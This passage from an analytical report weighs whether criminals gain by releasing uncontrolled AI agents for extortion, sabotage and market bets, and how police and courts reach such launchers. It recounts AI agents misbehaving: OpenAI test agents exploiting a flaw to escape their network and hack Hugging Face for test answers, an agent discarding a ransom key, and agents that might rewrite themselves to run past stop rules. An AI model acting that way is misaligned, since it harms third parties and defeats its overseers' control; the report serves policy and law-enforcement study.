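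Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a much larger survey, gives a higher figure. Of the 1,214 organisations in it that had data encrypted, 48% paid and got data back. That figure excludes thefts without encryption, where victims are less likely to pay, while Coveware and GuidePoint see only the victims who hire them. Neither 20% nor 48% is the true rate for all extortion, but both suggest that criminals need to convince many reluctant people.

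Some victims refuse to pay because they have backups. In the Sophos survey, 66% of the organisations used backups to recover data, up from 54% the year before, though some of them also paid. Only 2% got nothing back by any method, so broken programs such as Sicarii seem to be exceptions, and victims still have fairly good grounds for thinking a key will work.

Advisers also look at the attacker's history. An established group leaves a record of how it negotiates and whether its decryption programs work, which Veeam explains gives advisers some basis for predicting what it will do. They know much less about one-person operations, which might be exaggerating what they hold or be unable to deliver. They would also know little about a new ownerless agent. If many copies of it behaved consistently, advisers could learn its habits, but the first victims would have to pay without that evidence.

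Software might be more dependable than people in some ways. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a negotiation in January 2020 in which the attackers disappeared for several weeks. When they returned, they said a virus had made the whole team ill. Coveware thought this was a poor excuse until the COVID-19 pandemic, and now thinks the attackers may have been among its early victims. An agent wouldn't have fallen ill and could have handed over the key immediately, but this is also true of an agent that a criminal controls.

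### A threat that nobody can withdraw

Schelling also gave the best argument for an extortionist to give up control. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that negotiators can gain by losing the power to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an enemy who sees the fire knows that threats won't make the army leave.

Extortionists often lower their demands. In the Sophos survey, 51% of the organisations that paid a ransom paid less than the original demand. If nobody could lower the ransom an agent demanded, victims would have no reason to haggle, and some might pay in full. The police also couldn't frighten the agent's owner into handing over the keys.

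A fixed price is profitable only if it roughly matches what the victim can afford. The median demand in the same survey was $140,000 for organisations with revenue under $50 million and $5.7 million for those with revenue over $5 billion. A criminal who asks for too much can accept less. An agent unable to lower its price would lose the ransom, but letting it negotiate would give victims a reason to haggle again.

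If an agent will do harm whatever the victim does, the threat is credible but the victim has no reason to pay. The launcher therefore has to commit the agent both to harming people who refuse and to reliably sparing people who pay.

For encrypted files, such a rule is possible in principle. The victim could put the ransom into a smart contract, like those researchers designed for buying stolen keys, which would release the money only in exchange for the right key. If no key arrived by a deadline, the victim would get the money back. With such a contract, victims of JadePuffer's first program or of Sicarii would still have lost their data, but not the ransom.

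The victim would still have to check that the key the contract accepts unlocks all of their files. Unlocking one sample file is good evidence, but doesn't prove that the program encrypted everything else correctly. An organisation under attack would probably need outside experts to examine the contract and the ransomware. That might be worthwhile for a $400,000 ransom, but hardly for a $300 one, so the rule would be least useful for the small-ransom mass attacks that are easiest to run without supervision.

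The contract also would not stop the agent, or another copy of it, from attacking the same victim again. A human group can order its members to leave a victim who has paid alone. Copies of an ownerless agent could share a list of people who had paid, but the victim would have to trust every copy to check it.

A launcher can use such a contract to make that one promise binding and still control the agent. Only the exchange has to be beyond anyone's power to change.

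An agent with no owner might reassure victims who fear that a human gang will take the money and then demand more, but only if they knew that it had no owner. An agent under light control looks the same from the outside, and a criminal who still had the password could easily claim to have thrown it away. Since victims can't check that claim, they have little reason to pay extra because of it.

### Threats to publish stolen data

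When criminals steal data instead of encrypting it, there is no decryption key for a contract to check. A victim who pays for a key can test it immediately, as Veeam points out, but a victim who pays after a theft may receive only a message promising that the criminals have deleted the data. Even a video of the deletion would show only that one copy was gone.

Victims have learned partly from experience that extortionists may break their promises. When police took down LockBit in February 2024, they found data from victims who had paid the group to delete it. LockBit had broken its promise even though it had owners and a valuable brand. Coveware recalls that many advisers had assumed the group would keep its word because its future income depended on its reputation.

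In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole data about the customers of Klue, a market intelligence company. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a second criminal group also had the victims' names and samples of the data. According to Veeam, reports suggested that Icarus had itself been hacked. Even an extortionist who means to keep a promise to delete stolen data can't keep the data from being leaked if someone else has a copy.

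Coveware reports that leaked chats from another gang, the Silent Ransom Group, identified several victims that had paid to keep their incidents secret. An AI agent has no colleagues to leak its chats, but somebody could break into its records, and if nobody controlled the agent, the person who launched it couldn't move or delete them.

An automatic rule does little to convince victims that paying will keep their data private, because no program can prove that another copy doesn't exist. The rule could publish the data if the victim didn't pay by a deadline, but victims already believe that threat because publishing is so easy.

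A launcher might lose less by releasing an agent that steals data than one that encrypts it, because a promise not to leak data is worth little even when a human gang makes it. Suppose a leak would cost a victim $1 million and is 70% likely if they refuse to pay. If paying a human gang reduces the chance of a leak to 50%, the promise is worth $200,000. If paying an ownerless agent reduces it only to 60%, the promise is worth $100,000. Releasing the agent therefore halves the most the victim should pay, whereas in the encryption example it could reduce that amount by more than nine-tenths.

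Theft alone can still be very profitable. Large payments from law firms to the Silent Ransom Group helped push the average ransom payment Coveware reported to about $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, even as a record share of victims refused to pay. The group obtained these payments by calling employees and, in some cases, sending people into offices to pose as technicians. An agent could make the calls, but the visits would need people willing to work for it.

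Most victims are becoming harder to persuade. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in a 2021 campaign by the CL0P gang, when organisations were less sure what the thieves had taken and often saw payment as a way to end the problem. After the Silent Ransom Group leak, Coveware expects some groups to return to simpler attacks with more predictable results. If they go back to encrypting files, they will be selling decryption, which victims can test, and will need someone to make sure it works.

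## Sabotage for hire and bets on damage

An extortionist has to persuade the victim to pay, but a saboteur can get the money from someone else. A client can pay in full before launch, or the launcher can bet on the victim's losses. Either way, a equals b in the break-even condition, because the launcher loses no income by releasing the agent. Sabotage funded in these ways is the strongest exception to the claim that profit requires control.

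Whoever launches the agent still needs it to do the right damage. Control could affect whether it hits the right victim, when it acts and how far the harm spreads, and any of these could decide whether the client is satisfied or the bet pays off.

### What clients buy

The best-documented market for paid sabotage is for denial-of-service attacks on websites and home connections. Customers buy the attacks from sites known as booters, where they enter a victim in a web form. Karami, Park and McCoy (2015), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, examined leaked databases from two booters and data they collected from a third. Subscriptions normally cost $10 to $300 a month, depending on how long each attack could last and how many the customer could run at once. Even the longest attacks typically ended after one to three hours.

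A booter's customer therefore gets an attack that starts on request and stops by itself. *Assessing the Aftermath* mentions teenagers who disrupt online school exams and players who knock their opponents out of a game. An attack that came an hour late would be useless to them, and one that lasted all week would attract attention without helping them further.

Customers can also check that they got what they paid for by seeing whether the victim has gone offline. One of the booters that Karami and colleagues studied publicly listed its current attacks, with the target and the time remaining, unless the customer chose to hide them. The group behind another, Lizard Stresser, attacked the Xbox and PlayStation networks on Christmas Day 2014 and later said it did so to demonstrate the service.

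An ownerless agent could provide some of this, because the launcher can give it a target and a start time. But nobody could change them after launch. If the school postponed the exam, or the client settled the dispute with the victim, the agent would attack anyway.

Booters depend heavily on repeat customers. Over 18 months, a booter called Asylum Stresser earned about $35,400 from 3,963 subscribers, who launched more than 480,000 attacks. That is about seven cents an attack. Renewals brought in $16,025, or 45% of the income.

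A launcher who wants repeat business could still release a new agent for every job. The launcher would lose returning customers only if agents that nobody could correct did worse work. Such agents probably would do worse, at least on complicated jobs, because nobody could fix their mistakes or stop them from attacking the wrong victim.

Police closures give some idea of how much a booter's name is worth. After the FBI seized 15 booter sites in December 2018, *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found only a temporary drop in attack traffic, and one booter soon returned at a new web address. In December 2022 police seized the sites of 48 of the largest booters. According to *Assessing the Aftermath*, 25 of them came back, half of those within 19 hours. Most of the new addresses closely resembled the old ones, and operators, evidently wanting to keep their customers, gave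 them extra days on their subscriptions to make up for the interruption.

It didn't work very well. The new sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones had, but the number of attacks worldwide recovered within about six weeks, apparently helped by small new booters. Customers seem to have been willing to try an unfamiliar seller, which isn't surprising when unlimited attacks cost about $20 a month. A saboteur who does cheap jobs may not need much of a reputation.

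One customer's software kept sending requests to a closed booter for three-hour attacks on a few victims, sometimes hundreds of times a day, months after the police had seized the site's address. *Assessing the Aftermath* suggests that the customer was probably a reseller who hadn't noticed the closure. If so, the reseller's own customers were presumably paying for attacks that never happened.

### Who pays first

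Booters charge in advance, but the amounts are small. Clients have more reason to be careful when a job costs thousands of dollars, because they can't sue a saboteur who takes the money and does nothing. The trade in stolen data has the same problem. *The Dark Web and Capital Markets* (Brau, Itkonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that buyers may ask for a sample first, or put the money in escrow, where a third party holds it until the buyer has checked the data. Sellers may also rely on their reputations.

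A client can't inspect a sample of future sabotage, so they would have to rely mostly on escrow or the launcher's reputation. With escrow, the launcher gets paid only if the agent succeeds, and so has a reason to keep control of it until the money arrives. With reputation, the launcher can ask for the full price in advance but could lose future business if an agent goes wrong. The ideal client for someone planning to release an agent would pay a stranger a large sum up front and never want anything else, but there are probably few such clients.

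The police can discourage people from paying for attacks. Around the 2022 closures, Britain's National Crime Agency ran fake booter sites that let people register and then warned them that they were breaking the law, partly to make customers trust the market less. Someone who has heard of the fake sites has another reason not to send money to an unknown seller.

A standing criminal service doesn't fit the exception either. LoPucki cites a commentator's suggestion that a company run by an algorithm could broker assassinations. The company would collect a fee for each killing, so its founder would again depend on the agent to pass the money on.

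### When the damage spreads

NotPetya, a worm that encrypted files in June 2017, shows how far sabotage can spread beyond its target. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military for it. Its makers had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, but it did severe harm around the world, including in Russia. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it infected about 670,000 systems and caused roughly $10 billion in damage.

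Halstead and Righetti think that a worm like NotPetya took at least a year of work by one person with the level of skill a state can command. Its makers could also use powerful attack tools that had leaked from the US National Security Agency, yet they still couldn't confine the damage to one country. A criminal who gives an agent a list of permitted victims shouldn't be too confident that only those victims will be harmed.

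NotPetya is weaker evidence of how a criminal would weigh that risk. A government can accept some damage at home in order to hurt an enemy, and it can protect the people who did the work from arrest. The government behind NotPetya also had no paying client to disappoint. Someone who hires a saboteur to attack a rival company may use the same suppliers, bank or hosting company as the rival, and could lose more than the rival if the attack spreads. The saboteur might not care after being paid, but would then be hiding from a much larger investigation.

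An AI agent could also be more careful than a worm. NotPetya followed fixed rules, whereas a capable agent could read a computer's files to work out who owned it before damaging it, which would make release less dangerous for the client. But the agent in the JadePuffer attack could read files too, and it still apparently threw away the key that its ransom demand depended on.

### The Dortmund bombing

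Someone who launches an agent and bets on the damage doesn't need a client. The best-known example of such a bet involved no AI and very little computing.

On April 11, 2017, three bombs filled with metal pins exploded beside the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a German football club, as it left a hotel for a match. They injured a player and a police officer. The bomber, Sergej W., was a 28-year-old electrician who had taken out a loan to buy put options on the club's shares. A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date, so it becomes more valuable when the share price falls. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Get-Rich-Quick Scheme That Almost Killed a German Soccer Team* (2018) reports that he had noticed French shares fall after the Paris attacks of 2015, and thought an attack on a particular company would have a similar effect on its shares.

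Prosecutors said the bomber had bought about €44,000 worth of options on the day of the attack, according to SBS's *Borussia Dortmund bus bomber gets 14-year prison sentence*. He could have made up to €570,000, but only if the club's shares had become worthless. They fell 2% the next morning and had more than recovered by the end of the day. He sold most of the options at a loss.

He had tried to mislead the police with fake letters claiming the attack for Islamic State, and they investigated two men who had nothing to do with it. The police found him through his trades. Shortly after the bombing, an Austrian who traded sports shares emailed the club's lawyer to say that someone had bought 60,000 put options on the day of the attack. An order of that size was unheard of because the club's shares weren't widely traded, and the trader thought it made sense only if the buyer expected the price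 to fall very quickly.

Investigators contacted the bank whose subsidiary had processed the order. One of the purchases had come from the hotel's internet connection a few hours before the explosion. Hotel staff remembered a young man who had insisted on a room overlooking the entrance. The police arrested Sergej W. ten days after the attack. DW's *BVB bus attacker handed 14-year sentence* (2018) reported that a court convicted him of 28 counts of attempted murder in November 2018 and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

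Sergej W. set off the bombs by remote control, so he had a command link until the last moment, but the police found him through the bet. If he had released an agent to do the damage and kept no way to contact it, the bank would still have known whose account had bought the options. In the break-even condition, k would have been almost as large as h, so releasing the agent would have helped him very little.

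Someone using an AI agent wouldn't have to stay at the victim's hotel, and would leave fewer traces of other kinds. That is an advantage of acting from a distance, though, and a launcher who kept control of the agent would have it too. (The Dortmund case may also make such bets look easier to detect than they are, because nobody can study the ones that went unnoticed.)

A similar plot in the United States failed because an accomplice took the bombs to the authorities, who arrested Mark Barnett, a Florida man, in February 2017. Barnett had built at least ten bombs disguised as groceries and offered the accomplice $10,000 to put them in Target stores, according to the US Department of Justice's *Convicted Sex Offender Sentenced to 40 Years for Plot to Bomb Target Stores*. He expected to buy Target's shares cheaply after the explosions and profit when the price recovered. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida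 man indicted in alleged Target bomb plot* reported that, according to investigators, he also claimed to own options that would pay off when the shares fell.

An AI agent could replace an accomplice like this one in an attack on computers, although some models might refuse or quietly drop the plan, as some did in Squire's furniture fraud. But the launcher doesn't have to give up control of the agent to get this benefit.

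### Trading ahead of cyberattacks

Several studies suggest that people trade on cyberattacks before the public hears about them. *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Mitts and Talley, 2019) compared companies that were about to announce a data breach with similar companies that weren't. Before the announcements, put options on the breached companies had unusually high trading volume and numbers of outstanding contracts. *Informed Trading Surrounding Data Breaches in Options Markets* (Piccotti and Wang, 2019) found two such patterns, beginning about three and nine months before the announcement.

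Mitts and Talley worry that profits like these could subsidise hacking, because trading in a victim's shares is much safer than selling stolen data. But they acknowledge that the traders may have been employees who found out about the breach early. Institutional Investor's *First the Cyberattack Hits Then the Insider Trading* gives that explanation some support. It reports more informed trading in companies with weaker compliance controls, and less after October 2009, when data breaches began attracting more attention.

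Brau and colleagues looked at 215 disclosed breaches and found that offers to sell the companies' data on hidden criminal websites peaked three to four months before disclosure. Informed trading rose in the weeks when such offers were unusually common. Anyone who followed those websites could have made the trades, including an investor who had never met the hackers.

None of these studies identifies an attacker who caused damage to win a bet, though they do show that somebody is profiting from such bets. They also concern data theft, which a company may not discover for weeks, whereas sabotage is often obvious at once and leaves less time to trade on it secretly.

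A person who finds a serious security flaw in a company's product can also bet against the company's shares without attacking anyone. In 2016 the cybersecurity company MedSec told the investment fund Muddy Waters that it had found a flaw in pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical. Muddy Waters took a short position, which gains when a share price falls, and then published the flaw. The shares dropped by about 8%. Mitts and Talley think there was little reason under American law to object to this if the flaw was real. In Becker's terms, a would-be saboteur may have a profitable, legal alternative to crime.

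### Whether the damage pays

Betting on damage is also risky because share prices don't reliably fall after an attack. *Analysing The Impact Of A DDoS Attack Announcement On Victim Stock Prices* (2018) measured how victims' shares moved after news of denial-of-service attacks. Some fell more than expected, some rose, and others showed no clear effect. Brau and colleagues found little reaction on the day a company disclosed a breach, but significant losses after the estimated date of the breach, four to five months earlier. A launcher who correctly predicted the damage could therefore still bet at the wrong time.

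Options make timing more important because they expire. Suppose a launcher pays $20,000 for options that will be worth $100,000 if the victim's shares fall far enough within a month, and nothing otherwise. Before counting the risk of capture, the bet is worth making only if the chance of such a fall is above 20%. Suppose the chance is 25% with an ownerless agent and 30% with one that the launcher can correct or delay. Control then adds $5,000 to the expected winnings. If capture would cost $500,000, as in the earlier examples, releasing an ownerless agent is better only if it lowers the chance of capture by more than one percentage point.

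Release could easily fail that test if the police start their investigation from the trades. The bet isn't very attractive anyway, because at 25% the expected profit is only $5,000, and a 1% risk of capture would cancel it out.

The bettor must also avoid being hurt by the same fall in price. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on cryptocurrencies, gives a formula for someone who owns A coins, borrows and spends B coins while each is worth i, and buys back B coins to repay the loan once damage has lowered the price to l:

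profit = (i − l)(B − A)

An attacker who borrows coins and sells them gains when the price falls but loses on the coins they own, so they profit only if they have borrowed more coins than they own. If the price falls from $10 to $6, someone who owns 1,000 coins and has borrowed and sold 3,000 makes $8,000. Similarly, someone who bets on damage and launches an uncontrolled agent could lose more than they gain if the agent accidentally harms the shares, currency or bank that holds their savings. They know how large their bet is, but can't be sure how much else the damage will affect.

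### Who has a reason to let go

Releasing an agent that nobody controls suits someone who gets a single payment, doesn't care about collateral damage and has no reputation to protect. In sabotage for hire, these conditions tend to conflict, because a client is more willing to pay in advance if the saboteur has a reputation, and a saboteur with a reputation has a reason to avoid disasters. Booters avoid this problem by charging so little that customers can afford to be cheated, but they then need thousands of customers.

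The conditions are much more compatible in market bets, where the person who launches the agent is in effect also the client. Sergej W. and Barnett had no customers, and each wanted one large gain. Barnett told his accomplice that if someone had to die so that he could make money, "so be it". People like them are the most plausible profit-seeking users of an ownerless agent. They seem to be rare, although a successful bet would attract less notice than a failed one, and neither man made any money. It's also not obvious that they would want to give up control of the agent. After the bombing, Sergej W. considered trying again, and investigators found that he had searched for shares in cable-car companies. If he had used an agent that he could still direct, he could have chosen its next target.

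Even a launcher who meets all three conditions has no use for an agent that keeps running after the job is done. Suppose that a client pays $10,000 in advance and that, as in the earlier example of release, the launcher has a 0.2% chance of capture for every month the agent runs. If the agent stops after a month, the expected loss is $1,000 and the launcher comes out $9,000 ahead. If it keeps attacking people for a year, the expected loss grows to almost $12,000, which is more than the fee. (This assumes that the risk ends when the agent does. In reality the police can go on investigating, but they would at least have no new attacks to learn from.)

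An agent that shuts itself down would therefore serve the same launcher better. The launcher can set a stopping time before launch and then cut all contact, which gives whatever protection cutting contact offers while limiting the damage and the attention it attracts. Booters already sell attacks that stop at a set time. A time limit is also easier to build than the geographical limit that failed in NotPetya, because a program can check the time more reliably than it can identify whose computer it is on.

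The stopping rule could fail if the agent can rewrite its own program or find new computers to run on. It might then keep running past the deadline in its instructions, and the launcher would have no other way to stop it. For a simple job, the launcher would be safer using a simple agent on a server rented only until the end of the week.

Criminals who profit from lasting damage have the best reason to want an agent that runs indefinitely. A shop owner, for example, might use one to keep a rival's website offline. But the owner would be a suspect because he benefited from the attack, even if no command link connected him to the agent. And if he later bought the rival's business, the agent would keep attacking it.

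## Whether cutting the link protects the launcher

Most criminals, unlike a shop owner who attacks a rival, have no obvious connection to their victims, so the police have to find them some other way. One way is to look for the orders that a launcher keeps sending to an agent. That risk is the best general argument for release, because it applies to fraud and extortion as well as sabotage.

### The case for never making contact

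Every instruction is a chance to make a mistake, or to connect to a server that the police already control. Suppose that each contact has a chance e of exposing the launcher. Over n contacts, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each contact with the agent has a 0.1% chance of exposing the launcher, a launcher who contacts it every day has about a 31% chance of exposure within a year. With weekly contact the chance is about 5%, and with no contact this risk disappears.

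Release therefore does make the launcher safer, but in this example switching from daily to weekly contact already removes more than four-fifths of the risk. Payments can expose the launcher too. If each payment carried the same 0.1% risk, a monthly one would add about 1.2% a year, whether or not the launcher could still command the agent. (The formula assumes that the contacts are independent. That is doubtful, because once the police are watching a server, the next login may be enough.)

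Drug smuggling offers some evidence that distance protects the launcher. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (King, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on how AI could be used in crime, reports that prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, won more than 500 cases against smugglers who used manned submarines between 2000 and 2016, with an average sentence of ten years. An unmanned submarine has no crew to arrest, and King and colleagues think investigators might be unable to connect it to whoever sent it.

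But smugglers can still control a submarine that has no crew. American police have already seized remote-controlled ones carrying cocaine. These submarines help smugglers because nobody is on board who could go to prison or talk, and smugglers get that advantage without giving up control. Somebody also has to collect the cocaine, just as somebody has to collect an agent's earnings.

### How the police have found cybercriminals

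The case of LockBit, a ransomware group, shows how much police can learn by seizing a command system. In February 2024, police from ten countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, took over the site the group used to run its business. They seized 34 servers and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. Affiliates who logged in afterwards found a message from the police, who now had the group's chats and a list of 194 affiliates. In May, Britain, the United States and Australia named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as the group's leader, without fully explaining how they had identified him.

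This is good evidence for the argument for release, but much of what the police found, such as the list of affiliates, was there because LockBit had to manage people. A launcher with one agent and no affiliates would have no such list.

Prosecutors built cases against other LockBit suspects partly from evidence of payments. They traced part of a victim's ransom to a cryptocurrency address controlled by Ruslan Astamirov, an affiliate who later pleaded guilty. They also alleged that Rostislav Panev, a developer arrested in Israel in August 2024, had received about $10,000 a month from the group's leader, or more than $230,000 in all. According to prosecutors, Panev's computer also held passwords for LockBit's control panel and for a store of its source code. Someone who keeps light control of an agent would run a similar risk. Even if they never use the password, and so create no traffic for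 the police to watch, it is still evidence if the police find it.

Operation Endgame, a series of police actions that began in May 2024, targeted the suppliers of cybercrime, especially those behind programs that criminals use to install other malware. The first action took down more than 100 servers and led to four arrests. Europol, the EU's police agency, said one suspect had earned at least €69 million in cryptocurrency by renting out criminal infrastructure. The police also seized a customer database for Smokeloader, one of the programs used to install malware. In 2025 they matched usernames in it to real people and arrested or questioned several of them. Another action in November 2025 took down more than 1,000 servers, and Greek police arrested the main suspect behind VenomRAT, a program for controlling other people's computers.

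Some suspects made mistakes that had little to do with giving orders. American prosecutors charged 16 people over DanaBot, malware that Endgame targeted in May 2025, and revealed that some of the defendants had infected their own computers. A few apparently did so to test the malware and others by accident. The malware then copied their private files to servers that the FBI later seized. Someone who tests an AI agent before releasing it could make a similar mistake.

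An older case follows the same pattern. Investigators connected Ross Ulbricht to Silk Road, an online drug market, partly through a 2011 forum post where he advertised for technical help and gave his email address. When the FBI arrested him in 2013, he was logged in as the site's administrator, which helped prove what he had done. Releasing an agent might therefore make its launcher harder to convict, even when it doesn't stop the police from identifying them.

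Ilya Lichtenstein stole about 120,000 bitcoins from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016 and had nothing to control after the theft. American investigators followed the money through a long chain of accounts, found the keys to most of it in his online storage and arrested him in 2022. Sven Jaschan, the German teenager who wrote the Sasser worm in 2004, wasn't trying to make money. Acquaintances reported him to Microsoft, which paid two of them a $250,000 reward.

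These cases can be sorted by where the evidence came from:

| Source of evidence | Examples | Would release remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Command link | LockBit's management site, the passwords on Panev's computer, Ulbricht's open session | Yes, if the launcher never kept a link |
| Income channel | The ransom traced to Astamirov, Panev's monthly pay, the Bitfinex money, the Dortmund bomber's options | Only if the launcher also gave up the money |
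| Preparation and launch | Ulbricht's forum post, the DanaBot developers' infected computers, the people who knew Jaschan | No |

The table covers a handful of solved cases, and prosecutors may not disclose methods they want to use again. So it can't show how common each kind of evidence is, or give values for h and k, the chances of capture with and without control. But it does show that k can be well above zero for a launcher who wants to be paid, and that someone who has never sent an order can still be caught.

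The police also have to be able to reach the people they identify. Khoroshev was living in Russia, and naming him didn't lead to a prompt arrest.

### What prosecutors have to prove

Even a launcher whom the police identify might hope to escape conviction by blaming the agent. LoPucki reports that most commentators expect a substantial class of cases in which the people who launch intelligent agents won't be held responsible for what the agents do, because the agents behave unpredictably. This is known in the literature as the "accountability gap".

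Most serious crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty mind. When a person uses an autonomous agent, the agent performs the act, but only the person can have the guilty mind. King and colleagues explain that what prosecutors must prove about the person's state of mind depends on the crime. If the law requires intention, they must prove that the person meant to commit the crime by using the agent. If it requires knowledge, they must prove that the person knew the agent would or could commit the crime, but a complicated agent may do things that even its programmer didn't expect.

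Lawyers also distinguish direct intention, where a person is trying to bring about a result, from oblique intention, where they don't want the result but know it is virtually certain to follow. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) proposes definitions that could be used to test whether an algorithm itself intended something, and suggests that the answer might help a court decide whether the algorithm's owner was complicit. If an agent had planned a fraud from its first day, the launcher would at least find it harder to describe the fraud as an accident.

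Recklessness requires less than intention. A reckless person knows of an unjustified risk and takes it anyway. Negligence requires less still, because a defendant who didn't foresee the risk can be negligent if a reasonable person would have foreseen it.

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, compares three American cases that show how much criminal liability depends on what the defendant knew. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto with a dangerous fuel tank, but the jury acquitted it. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. But a California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had been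 out of control or had threatened someone in about 30 earlier incidents.

A criminal who releases an agent to make money illegally is in a worse position than Knoller, who didn't want her dogs to attack. The Tempe case might encourage a launcher to give up control of the agent, since the person who could have stopped the car faced charges and the people who built it didn't. But those engineers weren't trying to hit anyone, while the criminal intends to break the law.

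### An agent told only to make money

The first scenario in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, by legal researcher Joshua Krook (2026), is a more difficult case. A user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online to run the parts that need a human. The user comes back weeks later and is horrified. Krook concludes that the user isn't guilty under existing law because they didn't intend a crime. Krook also finds that the developer didn't foresee the crime, the agent isn't a legal person, and the hired workers may not have known what they were doing.

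Krook goes through five such scenarios and asks in each whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired workers would be liable. Only one of the 20 answers is a clear yes, and it is for a user who deliberately sets an agent to commit a crime, which describes most of the launchers in this report. Ten answers depend on what the person knew or intended, or on negligence, and nine are no. Five of those nine are for the agent itself, so the count makes the gap look wider than it is.

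Such a user can't escape liability by pointing out that the agent did the work. The law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through someone who doesn't know what is going on. Krook cites an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child, although he had meant to kill someone else and hadn't given the child the apple himself. King and colleagues call the same idea "perpetration-by-another", with the AI system as the instrument.

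The launcher has a better defence if the agent commits a different kind of crime from the one they intended. Krook thinks a user would be responsible for a larger crime of the same kind, but not for an unrelated one that they didn't foresee. For crimes in between, Krook relies on a 1985 ruling that made people liable for a further crime if they had foreseen it as a possibility. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016, and foresight is now only evidence of intention. A launcher whose agent committed extortion when told to commit fraud would therefore have a somewhat better chance in an English court than Krook suggests.

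A criminal might copy the innocent user's instruction, or tell the agent to make money by any means, while hoping that it will turn to crime. The words alone might not prove an intention to defraud, but some offences don't require that intention. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, someone who knowingly causes unauthorised acts on a computer can be guilty if they were reckless about the damage. A launcher who expected lawful work would not be guilty of this offence, because it requires knowing that the acts were unauthorised.

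In Britain, a launcher who takes or uses money that they know or suspect comes from crime can also commit a money-laundering offence, which carries a maximum sentence of 14 years. Krook's horrified user could go to the police on discovering the pyramid scheme. A launcher who found out and kept spending the proceeds would have a guilty mind by then, whatever they had intended at launch. The accountability gap is therefore narrowest for people who want the income, and they are the ones who would most like to use it.

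The launcher might try to avoid learning what the agent does. King and colleagues quote the legal scholar Rebecca Williams, who warns that complex AI gives people "a great incentive" to avoid learning what their systems are doing. But American courts recognise wilful blindness. According to Just Security, prosecutors can in some cases prove a defendant's state of mind by showing that they deliberately avoided learning the facts.

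A vague instruction also makes the agent less useful to a criminal. In Squire's furniture experiment, some models dropped the fraud even when their instructions described it, so a model told only to make money might well try to do so legally. The launcher could test several models to find one that commits crimes, but the tests would be evidence of the launcher's intent. Krook notes that prosecutors could use a user's prompts and chat logs as such evidence.

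Giving up control does help with one kind of legal responsibility. A military commander who knows their forces are committing crimes and doesn't take reasonable steps to stop them can be liable for that failure. King and colleagues report proposals to extend this rule to AI systems in armies and police forces. If courts applied something similar to criminals, a launcher with light control could be blamed for every day they left the agent running, while one who had released it could avoid that blame because they could no longer stop it. But they would still have to answer for releasing it, which is what prosecutors would care about most.

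### Anonymity without release

Krook's third scenario is closer to what a criminal would want. In it, nobody can identify the user or find the chat logs, so nobody can tell whether the agent is following orders. Krook concludes that the user would escape liability, and that the police might be tempted to go after the hired workers because nobody else can be identified.

In this scenario, the launcher escapes because nobody knows who they are, whether or not they can still command the agent. An anonymous launcher who keeps the password is just as safe until someone identifies them through the password, a payment or an old mistake. Giving up control removes the risk of being identified through the password, but it can't make a launcher anonymous again if they can be identified in another way.

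### Making the launcher answer for letting go

Krook proposes several changes to the law. Users and hired workers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove a guilty mind. Knowingly bypassing a model's safety guardrails could become a crime in itself. Companies that develop AI would be strictly liable for systemic risks, and courts could infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies instead of looking for one guilty executive. Krook rejects punishing the agents, partly because a user could start a new one.

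The proposal most relevant to release is modelled on Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable if it escapes. The user would count as the agent's keeper. If they knew the agent was dangerous and lost control of it, they would be responsible for the resulting harm, whatever they had intended. Under such a law, releasing an agent would help to establish the user's liability.

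Krook admits that the rule might not cover an agent that had never behaved dangerously. Some lawyers also object to strict liability for serious crimes. According to King and colleagues, Williams argues that a guilty mind is central to the criminal law's right to condemn anyone, and that courts shouldn't drop the requirement because it is hard to prove. The guardrail offence would apply to some criminals before their agents did any harm, but it could also apply to researchers, and it wouldn't cover a model without guardrails.

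These reforms would make conviction more likely once the police had found a launcher, but none of them would help the police find one. They would therefore matter only to a launcher who thinks they might be identified.

Civil law already allows claims against people who didn't intend harm. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the agents that broke into Hugging Face. KQED reports that the agents found an unknown flaw in a service on OpenAI's research network and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They targeted Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might be storing the answers to their test.

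California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested the technology without enough safeguards and monitoring (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If the court agrees, others could find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected their agent to commit a crime they hadn't asked for.

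OpenAI's position is very different from a criminal's. It was running a test, didn't want its agents to attack another company, and kept the computers they ran on. Plaintiffs also know whom to sue. California wants court-ordered changes, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), and OpenAI can carry them out. The launcher of an ownerless agent couldn't obey an order to stop it, and would find it much harder than OpenAI to call the attack an accident because they had released the agent on purpose.

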